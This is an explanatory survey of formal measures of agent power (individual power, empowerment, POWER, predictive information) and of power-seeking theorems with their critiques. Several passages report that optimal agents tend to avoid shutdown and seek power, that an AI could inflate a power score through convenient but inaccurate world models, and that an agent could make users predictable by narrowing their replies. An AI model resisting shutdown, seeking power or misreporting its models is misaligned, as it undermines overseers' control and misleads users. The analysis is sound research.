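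Heitzig and Potham derive this form partly from axioms. The axioms require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what follows, to be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and to be computable one step at a time. They still allow the capabilities to be transformed before averaging, and the average to be transformed afterwards. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest version, an ordinary average with a discount, which they call a "pragmatic choice".

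Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, or never entering a room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend capability to such goals by finding the earliest moment when success is guaranteed. The apple goal is guaranteed at the first bite after the coffee, while the room goal is guaranteed only at the end of the period, because the person might still go in before then. They also allow γ to equal 1 when the period is finite, which makes capability a plain probability.

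### From capability to individual power

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over goals *g*, of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is the reliability exponent. Each of Heitzig and Potham's axioms for this step settles one feature of the formula.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | All goals go through the same function |
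| Monotonicity | Raising any capability raises power, without sudden jumps | The function is continuous and increasing |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two states has no effect on which state ranks higher | The goals' contributions add up |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with zero capability changes nothing | An unreachable goal contributes 0 |
| Reliability | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
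| Delay | Discounting all capabilities by the same factor leaves the ranking of states unchanged | The function is a power, C^ζ, and the upward curve makes ζ greater than 1 |
| Additivity | Power over two unconnected situations is the sum of the power over each | The logarithm |

Two noisy panels side by side illustrate additivity. There are four combinations of lamps, and the user gets whichever one they want with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With ζ = 1, the sum is 3.24, and its logarithm is 1.696 bits, exactly twice the 0.848 bits of a single noisy panel.

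The reliability axiom is the most debatable. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total. If ζ were 1, as it effectively is in Côté's sum, the two people would tie, because 1 + 1 equals 4 × 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sums are 2 and 1, which gives the first person 1 bit and the second person none. Heitzig and Potham want the first person to count as more powerful so that an AI system pursuing this objective has a reason to reduce uncertainty.

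### The two lamps

For the panel with two buttons and two lamps, let the goals be "the red lamp lights" and "the blue lamp lights", and let γ be 1. We leave out the starting state, in which both lamps are off. A user who knows the wiring presses whichever button is more likely to light the lamp they want.

| Wiring | Capability for red | Capability for blue | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
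|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.848 | 0.696 | 0.531 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Swapped, user knows the wiring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped, user trusts the labels | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 1 |

Raising 2 to the individual power gives an effective number of goals the user can attain for certain. On the noisy panel, that number is 1.8 with ζ = 1 and 1.62 with ζ = 2. On the swapped panel, a user who trusts the labels presses red to get red but lights the blue lamp every time. Both capabilities are therefore zero and the logarithm has no finite value, although empowerment is still 1 bit.

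The value is negative when the capabilities, each raised to the power ζ, add up to less than 1, which is what one certain goal contributes. On the random panel with ζ = 2, they add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Heitzig and Potham rule out negative values by requiring every possible state to belong to at least one goal, a condition they call coverage. The person has then always attained at least one goal, so the sum is never below 1. On the panels, coverage would add the goal "both lamps are off", which the user has already attained before pressing anything. With ζ = 2, the scores would be 1 bit for the fixed panel, 1.585 for the reliable one, 1.390 for the noisy one, 0.585 for the random one, and 0 for the user who trusts the labels on the swapped panel. The order of the panels would stay the same.

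But the fixed panel now scores 1 bit, although its user still controls nothing, because capability is the chance of getting what one pursues, whether or not the pursuit made any difference. Without the starting state, the panel scores zero only because it guarantees exactly one goal and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Adding the goal "some lamp lights" would raise its score to 1 bit again. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires a measure of power to register steering and not luck. Individual power can fail that requirement when goals overlap. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham suggest preventing this double counting by choosing the goals so that every course of events fulfils exactly one of them.

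Even then, a reliability exponent above 1 makes the measure mix luck with control. Suppose a panel gives users the lamp they want 70% of the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 × 0.49 = 0.98, and individual power is −0.03 bits, slightly less than on the fixed panel, where users have no influence. This could not happen with ζ = 1. In that case, if the goals don't overlap and together cover every outcome, a fully rational agent facing a single choice has zero individual power exactly when all its actions have the same effect. Adopting the reliability axiom means losing that property in exchange for a preference for certainty.

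### Why 2?

The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly because it makes the scale of power symmetric. Suppose there are *k* possible outcomes, each a separate goal. If the person can bring about any of them for certain, their individual power is log₂ *k*, and one might say that the person has all the power and nature has none. If one particular outcome happens whatever the person does, individual power is zero, and neither has any. If chance picks among the outcomes with equal probability whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, and nature has all the power. This last value is the negative of the first only if ζ = 2.

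This argument concerns the neatness of the scale, and it works only without the coverage condition, because that condition rules out negative values. Heitzig and Potham add that ζ = 2 simplifies the formula relating individual power to empowerment and makes individual power resemble a known variant of entropy. Neither point is about how much certainty matters to the person.

### What people prefer

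How much people value certainty is an empirical question. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that have not yet been announced. In their game, a gold coin appeared at random in one of the outer squares of a three-by-three room. Rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how many squares each action might lead to. Participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in before they knew where the coin would appear. They knew that the experimenter would then select the best action available in the room, so their own skill did not matter. Each of the 71 participants made 132 such choices among 12 rooms.

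Suppose one room has two actions that each lead to one square for certain, and another has two actions that each lead to either of two squares with equal probability. The chance of getting the coin is one in four in both rooms. Someone who cares about certainty will prefer the first room, where they can definitely reach two squares, while someone who cares about possibility will prefer the second, where they might reach any of four.

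Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted a measure with a parameter ℓ that plays the same role as ζ. For each square, the measure takes the highest probability of reaching it with any action. It then emphasises squares that can be reached for certain if ℓ is above 1, and squares that can possibly be reached if ℓ is below 1. At ℓ = 1 it amounts to counting distinct actions. This measure fit 50 participants best and predicted more than 80% of their choices. A simple count of the available actions fit another 17 best, and a model that gave each room its own value fit the remaining 4 best.

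Of the 50 participants, about two thirds preferred possible reachability, contrary to the reliability axiom, and one third preferred certain reachability. Heitzig and Potham chose the axiom for the incentives it gives an AI system, not to describe how people judge their own control, so this result doesn't refute it. But an AI system using ζ = 2 might "empower" many people by giving them the room they would have turned down.

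The participants also filled in questionnaires about how much they feel in charge of their lives and how well they tolerate uncertainty. Those who reported feeling more in charge tended to have lower values of ℓ, but Modirshanechi and his co-authors say that this needs more data. The study was small and measured preferences between artificial rooms with a single step to take. A fuller account, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, reports that the measure also predicted people's preferences when they were preparing to avoid punishments.

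### Which goals, and how many?

Individual power depends on the list of goals. If a traveller can choose between a red car and a blue car, it matters whether the list has one goal for "travel by car" or one for each colour. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list may divide some goals into many more variants than others, or include some goals that are much broader than others. Either would distort the result, and someone could choose the list to get the result they wanted.

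Dividing outcomes more finely can raise or lower individual power. Suppose the red lamp on the reliable panel can glow in ten different shades, and each shade becomes a separate goal. If the user can select the shade, there are now eleven goals they can attain for certain, and individual power rises from 1 bit to 3.46. If the shade varies at random, the user attains each one with probability 0.1. With ζ = 1, the ten shades together still contribute 1 to the sum, so individual power stays at 1 bit. With ζ = 2, they contribute only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and individual power falls to 0.14 bits. This drop comes only from counting the shades as separate goals, since the user can still light either lamp at will. Empowerment would remain at 1 bit when the shade is random.

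One way to avoid choosing a list is to treat every possible state as a goal. Heitzig and Potham show that, if no two paths lead to the same state, one can then calculate individual power step by step, without going through the goals one at a time:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × the sum, over next states *s′*, of p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches *s′* next if they try to, and the 1 stands for the current state, which they have already attained. The reliable panel gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, or 1.585 bits, as it did under the coverage condition. But someone must now choose the list of states instead of the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025) advised against using single states as goals, partly because the result would behave badly whenever someone refined the model of the world. The random shades are one such refinement.

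Individual power can also mislead when the list of goals is incomplete. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and a board of seven switches unrelated to them. An AI assistant can either let the person flip the switches while blocking all four goals, or freeze the switches and let the person pursue the goals. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and 3.70 bits in the second. Capability for every goal rises from 0 in the first case to 1 in the second, so individual power ranks the second case higher. That ranking is sensible if the list contains everything the person might want. If the person also enjoys flipping the switches, individual power leaves out something that empowerment counts.

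### When individual power exceeds empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never smaller than empowerment if every outcome is a goal, the agent is fully rational, there is only one step and ζ = 1. Their proof uses a general fact about channel capacity. If one scores each action by how far its outcome probabilities diverge from a reference distribution, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the highest score is an upper limit on empowerment, whichever distribution one picks. They pick the distribution that gives each outcome its highest attainable probability divided by Z, the sum of all these highest probabilities. No action can make an outcome more than Z times as probable as it is in this distribution, so no action can score more than log₂ Z, which equals individual power when ζ = 1.

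On the noisy panel, Z is 1.8 and the pattern gives each lamp a probability of 0.5. Pressing red lights the red lamp with probability 0.9, which is 1.8 times its probability in the pattern, and the blue lamp with probability 0.1, which is 0.2 times. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 0.848 and −2.322 bits. Empowerment is their average, weighted by the probability of each lamp lighting, so it is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits. Individual power is 0.848 bits, with no separate term for when the wrong lamp lights.

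Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors compared individual power and empowerment, with ζ = 1, in 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits and empowerment 0.585 bits. The two measures ranked a pair of situations in the same order roughly four times out of five. Every outcome was a goal and every agent chose the best action, so the simulation left out the two main reasons for the measures to differ.

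For larger ζ, the guarantee covers only a reduced form of empowerment, which subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. Ordinary empowerment can then exceed individual power. For example, the panel that works 70% of the time has 0.12 bits of empowerment but slightly negative individual power when ζ = 2.

### Agents that make mistakes

The guarantee also fails when the agent is not fully rational. If the user of the reliable panel presses the wrong button one time in five, both capabilities fall to 0.8. With ζ = 1, individual power is then log₂ 1.6 = 0.678 bits. Empowerment is still 1 bit because it depends only on what the buttons do, not on how the user uses them.

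Heitzig and Potham consider this an advantage and illustrate it with menus. Suppose a person chooses from *k* options, each leading to a different outcome, and picks the one they want e^β times as often as any particular wrong one, where β measures how rational they are. Empowerment is log₂ *k*, so it always rises with the length of the menu. Individual power is highest when *k* is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is the reliability exponent. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has six options and gives 1.09 bits. With fifty options, the person finds the right one only 13% of the time, and individual power is −0.22 bits, although empowerment is 5.64 bits. The limit on menu length depends on the exponent as well as the person's mistakes, because with ζ = 1 extra options would always increase individual power, though by less and less.

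Mistakes can also make it worthwhile for a robot to ask before acting. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and γ is 0.99. If the robot obeys the first command, the person's capability is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If the robot asks for confirmation and starts again whenever the two answers differ, it does the wrong thing only when the person makes the same mistake twice in a row. Capability rises to 0.964, despite the extra time. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the further delay reduces capability more than the added accuracy increases it.

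All of these results depend on the model of the person. In the 2025 version, the modelled person acts from a mix of habit and imperfect calculation, and expects the AI system to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say they included this pessimism to get the system to make commitments, not for realism. The system then uses its own behaviour, not what the person fears it will do, to calculate how often the person would succeed. The resulting number is partly an estimate of what the person can do and partly a way to make the system behave well.

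An AI system that uses such a measure to guide its actions could also raise the score by adopting a model that overstates what the person knows or can do. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and lists of goals, and that the risk is greatest for the model of human behaviour. On the swapped panel, a system that wrongly assumed the user knew the wiring would report 1 bit of power for someone who gets the wrong lamp every time.

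## How well could an agent do across many possible goals?

Individual power treats a goal as something a person either attains or misses, but many goals can be met to different degrees. A traveller may like the red car best, accept the blue one, and hate walking. Reinforcement learning represents such a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a number. The value of a state is the total reward an agent collects from then on, with later rewards discounted. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) measure an agent's power by the value it could obtain, averaged over many reward functions, and call this measure POWER. The calculation for a state *s* has five steps.

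1. Draw a reward function R from some chosen distribution.
2. Find V*(*s*), the value that an optimal agent would obtain from *s* under R.
3. Subtract R(*s*), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because the agent can no longer do anything about it.
4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount factor.
5. Repeat for all the other reward functions and take the average, weighted by their probabilities.

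In one line:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

The factor in the fourth step puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. An agent that gets the same reward *r* at every future step collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. Without the factor, values would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Turner and colleagues work out three small cases in which each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. POWER is 1/2 at a dead end, which the agent can never leave, because that is the average reward of a single state. POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards, if the agent can either stay put or move to a second state and stay there. If the agent can visit the second state but must come straight back, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 7/12 for a patient agent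 (γ near 1). This is lower than 2/3 because, when the second state is better, the agent can collect its reward only every other step.

If an agent can immediately reach any of *n* states and stay there, its average best reward is *n*/(*n* + 1). A second state therefore adds 0.167, while a tenth adds 0.009. Empowerment would be log₂ *n*, which grows without limit, whereas POWER cannot exceed the average of the highest reward found anywhere in the environment.

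### The panels again

Suppose a lamp on the two-button panel stays lit permanently once the user presses a button. POWER is then the average reward from the best available press, whatever the discount factor. If the two lamps' rewards are independent and uniform, the better lamp is worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3. The noisy panel's POWER is therefore 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633. The other two columns below use different distributions, in which one lamp's reward always lies between 0.5 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 0.5.

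| Wiring | Both lamps 0 to 1 | Red lamp always better | Blue lamp always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reliable | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Noisy | 0.633 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swapped, user knows the wiring | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Swapped, user trusts the labels | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first column, a user with no influence still has a POWER of 0.5. The noisy panel's score is four fifths of the way from 0.5 to the reliable panel's score, which matches the 0.8 by which pressing red instead of blue changes the probability of a red lamp. Measured by empowerment, the noisy panel is only slightly more than halfway between no influence and the reliable panel.

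The last row needs a variant of the measure, because ordinary POWER assumes an agent that plays perfectly. Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption can be odd, since some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Their variant replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. The user who trusts the labels always gets the worse lamp, which is worth 1/3 on average.

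They illustrate the variant with an environment that has five end states and an astronomically large number of actions. Two end states on the left are easy to find. Of the three on the right, one is easy to find and the other two each require one exact action. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows everything has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left, so it gains power by going right. An agent that has never found the two rare actions can reach only one end state on the right. Its POWER is 1/2 there and still 2/3 on the left, so it gains power by going left.

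### Which rewards, and what holds for most of them

The second column of the table shows how much POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If red is always better, a panel that lights the red lamp whatever the user does scores as high as one the user controls completely, and higher than the noisy panel. Someone who picked the distribution could make almost any state look powerful, including a dead end.

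Turner and colleagues deal with this by considering different ways to assign the same rewards to states. Imagine two rooms. One has a white lamp that always lights. The other has a red lamp and a blue lamp, and the user chooses which one to light. The three lamps carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The white lamp has the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the room with two lamps is better in the other four.

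Nearly the same conclusion follows without counting. If an order favours the white lamp, swapping the white and red lamps' rewards puts the highest reward in the room with two lamps. Each order that favours the white lamp has a different counterpart, so at least as many orders favour the room with two lamps. The same argument works whenever one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, and it applies to distributions of rewards as well as single reward functions. Turner and colleagues then say that the state whose options include the copy has at least as much POWER for "most" distributions. If a distribution treats all states alike, as in the first column, shuffling the states leaves it unchanged, so the ranking is guaranteed for that distribution.

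This "most" counts every shuffle equally, but the paper notes that some shuffles may be much more likely than others to describe a real agent. The theorem also requires an exact copy. The noisy panel offers no certain lamp, so it does not contain a copy of the fixed panel's one certain lamp, and the theorem does not determine which panel gives more POWER. Each panel gives more POWER in one of the last two columns of the table.

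### Comparison with empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits these environments better than empowerment does. Empowerment is measured over a chosen horizon, and in one of their environments it never converges as the horizon grows, because the number of states the agent can reach in exactly *n* moves depends on whether *n* is even or odd. POWER includes all future steps, discounted by γ, and converges as γ approaches 1.

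The other example concerns control over the route as well as the destination. Two lamps light one after the other, each either red or blue. On one machine the user chooses the first colour and the second lamp copies it, while on another the user chooses both colours. On both machines, the lamp that lights at each step can be either colour, so empowerment is 1 bit whether measured over one step or two. But if each colour of each lamp has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest total reward the user can get averages 1.233 on the copying machine and 1.333 on the other. Turner and colleagues concede that treating the whole sequence of states as the outcome could fix empowerment. In this example it would then be 1 bit for the copying machine and 2 bits for the other.

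### From a measure to a prediction

Turner and colleagues study agents that aim to maximise their average reward in the long run. They prove that, under most reward functions, such an agent does best by ending up in the larger of two similar sets of final situations, provided it can't get from one set to the other later. Being switched off is usually a single situation with no way out, while an agent that keeps running can end up in many, so avoiding being switched off is optimal under most reward functions. They also apply the result to Pac-Man without its usual score, where walking straight into a ghost is a mistake under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states.

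The best action is not always the one that leads to more POWER. In one example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The northern state gives access to three end states, two of which the agent can also reach by going northeast. North is optimal only when the third end state is the best, which is true for one in three reward functions. For the others, going north takes longer than going northeast.

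The theorems also cover only optimal agents that see the full state of their environment. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends them to "retargetable" procedures, roughly those one can redirect towards other outcomes by changing their parameters. Turner argues that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable, and proves that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

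### Options that cannot be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses utilities for final outcomes instead of repeated rewards. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of these outcomes. Its power at each position depends on the available lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the extra lotteries let the agent shift a little probability towards whichever outcomes it prefers, it is practically certain to choose that position.

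Such clear cases are rare, because most choices give something up. So Tarsney considers a single number that would rank all positions. It is the highest probability the agent could give an event, averaged over all events, where an event is any set of outcomes. The two-lamp panel has four events: no lamp lights, red lights, blue lights, and either lamp lights. On the reliable panel, the highest probabilities are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. The noisy panel scores 0.7, and the fixed and random panels both score 0.5.

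An example with two panels shows where this goes wrong. Each panel has four lamps, exactly one of which lights. On the first panel, the user rules out one lamp, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3. On the second, the user raises one lamp's probability to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

| | Ruling one out | Boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for an agent that only wants to avoid one lamp | 1 | 5/6 |
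| Chance of success for an agent that wants one particular lamp | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average highest probability over all 16 events | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| POWER with independent uniform rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average over events and POWER with uniform rewards both give the two panels the same score. But an agent that is easy to please will choose to rule a lamp out, while an agent that is hard to please will choose to boost one. If almost all the agents in a population were of one kind, almost all would make the same choice, even if nobody knew which lamps they cared about.

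Tarsney uses this pair of options to prove that no complete ranking can work. He requires that a higher-ranked option be more likely to attract an agent with random goals, and that equally ranked options be equally likely to attract it. The distribution of goals must treat all outcomes alike, exclude no possible set of preferences, and give no weight to complete indifference. These conditions are meant to express ignorance about the agent's goals, but they still allow nearly all agents to be easy to please, or nearly all to be hard to please, and the two cases reverse the order of the options. One can always compute a number for each option from a given distribution, as POWER does, but it will predict agents' choices only if that distribution resembles the distribution of their actual goals.

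### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Even a correct ranking of positions leaves out what an agent must give up to reach the better one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve many ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. Whether an agent will seek power depends on what it would have to give up, its chance of success and its alternatives, and what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. Gallow adds that power is useful if defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, but so are trivial things, such as birthday candles, when they are free.

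To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices they would make rational. In any single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. A bias can appear when a choice is the first step of a sequence. In the example of the two rooms, the agent preferred the room with two lamps in four orders out of six because it was comparing one lamp with the better of two. Gallow finds the same bias when an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others. If its desires concern only the prizes, it will wait nine times in ten.

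Gallow finds two more biases. In many simple decisions, the agent is more likely than not to keep its current desires, since an agent with changed desires might later choose something it now dislikes. The agent also leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results averages the agent's likes and dislikes, so it tends to rank in the middle, while an act with a certain result is more often the best or the worst option. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

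None of this is quite a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. All else being equal, a bias towards having more choices later favours roulette, because no choices follow the safe option. Gallow also warns against reading "more likely than the alternatives" as "likely". For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

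Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raised objections to the theorems themselves, and his *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops them further. One objection is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues themselves say that the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture. Another objection is that agents have several goals at once. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

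The most damaging objection to the measure itself is about how it counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. With 99 states and independent uniform rewards, a patient agent's POWER there would be about 0.99, compared with 1/2 for the shutdown state. Either engineers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but accepting it means giving up counting states. Shuffling rewards treats two ways of counting sheep as no more alike than counting sheep and running a factory. The shades of the red lamp caused the same problem for individual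 power, and here too someone has to decide which differences between states matter.

Thorstad also questions whether shuffled rewards are relevant to any actual agent. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her might value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping those values is mathematically possible, but that doesn't show that this person could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making this person any more likely to commit one. How the agent acquired its values matters, but the theorems contain no model of learning or training. Extending them to retargetable procedures doesn't solve this, because the extension still counts parameter settings rather than showing which ones training will produce. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try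 to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

Another response is to keep a measure of power but drop the prediction that most goals favour seeking it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses no distribution of rewards and acknowledges that it therefore can't show whether the prediction holds. It calls that claim "the contested step of the original theorems".

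### Near-absolute power

Tarsney accepts much of the criticism but thinks it is weaker when an agent could gain enough power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, can do better than that by its own standards, so the difficulty with ranking disappears. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

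The four lamps example shows how much risk an agent might take to gain more power. Suppose an agent has the panel that rules one lamp out, and can gamble it for full control over the four lamps, with failure meaning the worst outcome. An agent that wants one particular lamp has a 1/3 chance of getting it now, so it would accept up to a 2/3 risk of failure. An agent that wants to avoid one lamp can already do so for certain, so it would accept no risk. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and for cases where seeking power has serious downsides. He also thinks his results support few conclusions about a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it rules out a quiet private life.

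Tarsney mostly leaves open how much more likely an agent with random goals is to choose more power over less, because the answer depends on the exact distribution of goals. He thinks the precise figure hardly matters to worries about catastrophe, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to justify them. He does not argue that such a system's goals would be close to random, so his argument doesn't rule out values that reliably make it avoid power or make its power harmless.

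## Can an agent predict well without control, or control without predicting?

Empowerment, individual power and POWER all measure what an agent's actions can change, but not how well it can forecast. An agent can rank highest in one of these abilities and lowest in the other. Richard Csaky proves this in *Prediction and Empowerment* for worlds where all apparent randomness comes from not knowing the initial state.

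A locked cabinet illustrates the proof. It contains four switches, each set up or down by a coin toss. The 16 possible settings are equally likely, so anyone outside has 4 bits of uncertainty about the switches.

Suppose the cabinet has a window and the buttons on the outside do nothing. A visitor who looks through the window knows all 4 bits but has zero empowerment. Now suppose the cabinet has no window, but has eight lamps on the outside that the visitor can turn on or off individually. The visitor can produce 256 patterns of light, and so has 8 bits of empowerment, but learns nothing about the switches.

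In the remaining case, the cabinet has no window but has a reset button that turns all four switches down. After pressing it, the visitor can predict with certainty how the switches stand, without learning how they stood before. Csaky calls this overwriting. A visitor who looked inside would predict the final setting equally well, so a test that scores only those predictions can't distinguish the two visitors. Csaky's example is a language-model agent that makes a user's answers predictable by forcing the user into a narrow set of replies instead of working out what the user wants.

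Csaky also calculated what agents with different objectives would do given a 4-bit hidden variable and an irrelevant 8-bit variable they could set. An agent that maximised empowerment set the irrelevant variable. An agent that only had to forecast the final state overwrote the hidden variable. Asked afterwards for the hidden variable's original value, both could only guess, and were right one time in 16. An agent whose objective included the remaining uncertainty about the hidden variable inspected it and was always right. These results follow from how Csaky set up the choices, so they don't show how often trained agents would behave this way. The forecasting agent could have forecast equally well by inspecting the hidden variable, and overwrote it only because Csaky broke the tie that way.

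### What each route costs

An agent that predicts by finding out the value of a hidden variable needs memory to retain it. To retain the setting of four two-position switches, the agent needs at least 16 distinguishable memory states, or 4 bits. In general, the memory must have at least as many bits as the entropy of the hidden variable.

Overwriting takes actions instead. If each step offers two actions, the visitor needs at least four steps to be able to put the switches into any of the 16 settings, whatever their starting positions. Three steps allow only eight different sequences. The reset button needs only one press because it can produce only one setting. Pressing it makes the future predictable but gives the visitor very little choice about what that future will be.

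An agent can also combine the two routes. If the reset button turns down only the two switches on the left, the visitor must still know the positions of the two on the right to predict the final setting, and that requires 2 bits of information. Csaky proves that, in general, an agent that predicts the final state perfectly must have at least as much information about the original state as the final state preserves.

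Control can also depend on knowledge, as it did on the coin-wired panel. If each of four buttons flips one switch, a visitor must know how the switches are currently set to get them into a chosen setting. If the buttons instead *set* a switch up or down, the visitor doesn't need to know where it was. So to be sure of reaching a chosen state, an agent must either know enough about the current state or have actions that work regardless of it.

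### When one measure can stand in for the other

Designers often train an agent on one measure in the hope of improving another. Csaky works out how much they can lose by doing so. Each available option has a score from 0 to 1 on both measures, and its difference is the first score minus the second. A designer who picks the best option on the first measure can fall short of the best score on the second by at most the largest difference minus the smallest.

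If three options score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for prediction and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for control, each option's prediction score is 0.2 higher than its control score. The gap between the largest and smallest difference is therefore zero, and the best option for prediction is also the best for control. In the cabinet example, looking through the window scores 1 for prediction and 0 for control, while operating the lamps scores 0 and 1. The differences are 1 and −1, so the gap is 2. A gap that large guarantees nothing, because the most anyone can lose on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1.

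An agent that picks the option with the highest prediction score can give up some control, even if that option scores the same on both measures. Suppose one option scores 0.8 for both prediction and control, and another scores 0.7 for prediction and 1 for control. The agent picks the first, and has 0.2 less control than the second would have given it.

### Predictive information

Some researchers have proposed a form of prediction as a general drive for robots, in competition with empowerment. Predictive information is the mutual information between a robot's past and future sensor readings:

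predictive information = H(future) − H(future | past)

H(future) is the entropy of the future readings, and H(future | past) is the entropy that remains once the past readings are known. The first term is large when the readings are varied, and the second is small when they are predictable. A robot that stands still scores zero because nothing varies, and a robot whose readings are pure noise scores zero because nothing is predictable. To score well, a robot must produce varied readings that can be predicted from past ones.

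Unlike the formula for empowerment, the formula for predictive information doesn't contain the robot's actions. They matter only through the readings they help to produce, and the calculation uses the robot's actual policy instead of the best possible distribution of actions. The two measures can therefore easily diverge. The table compares them for someone who uses a two-lamp panel many times, with predictive information calculated from one lamp to the next.

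| Panel and user | Predictive information (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps alternate on a timer, buttons do nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable wiring, user alternates between buttons | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable wiring, user tosses a coin each time | 0 | 1 |
| Reliable wiring, user always presses red | 0 | 1 |
| Random wiring | 0 | 0 |

The timer gives as much predictive information as a user who deliberately alternates between the buttons, so predictive information does not measure control. It may still lead a robot to behave usefully.

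*Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) describes an earlier experiment with a chain of wheeled robots. The experimenters calculated predictive information from a single sensor, which counted the turns of one robot's wheel. Predictive information was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to get around effectively. This is probably because a wheel gives erratic readings when it is constantly pulled in different directions, and monotonous ones when the chain is stuck. The readings from one wheel therefore revealed something about the coordination of the whole chain, but not how much any one robot contributed to it.

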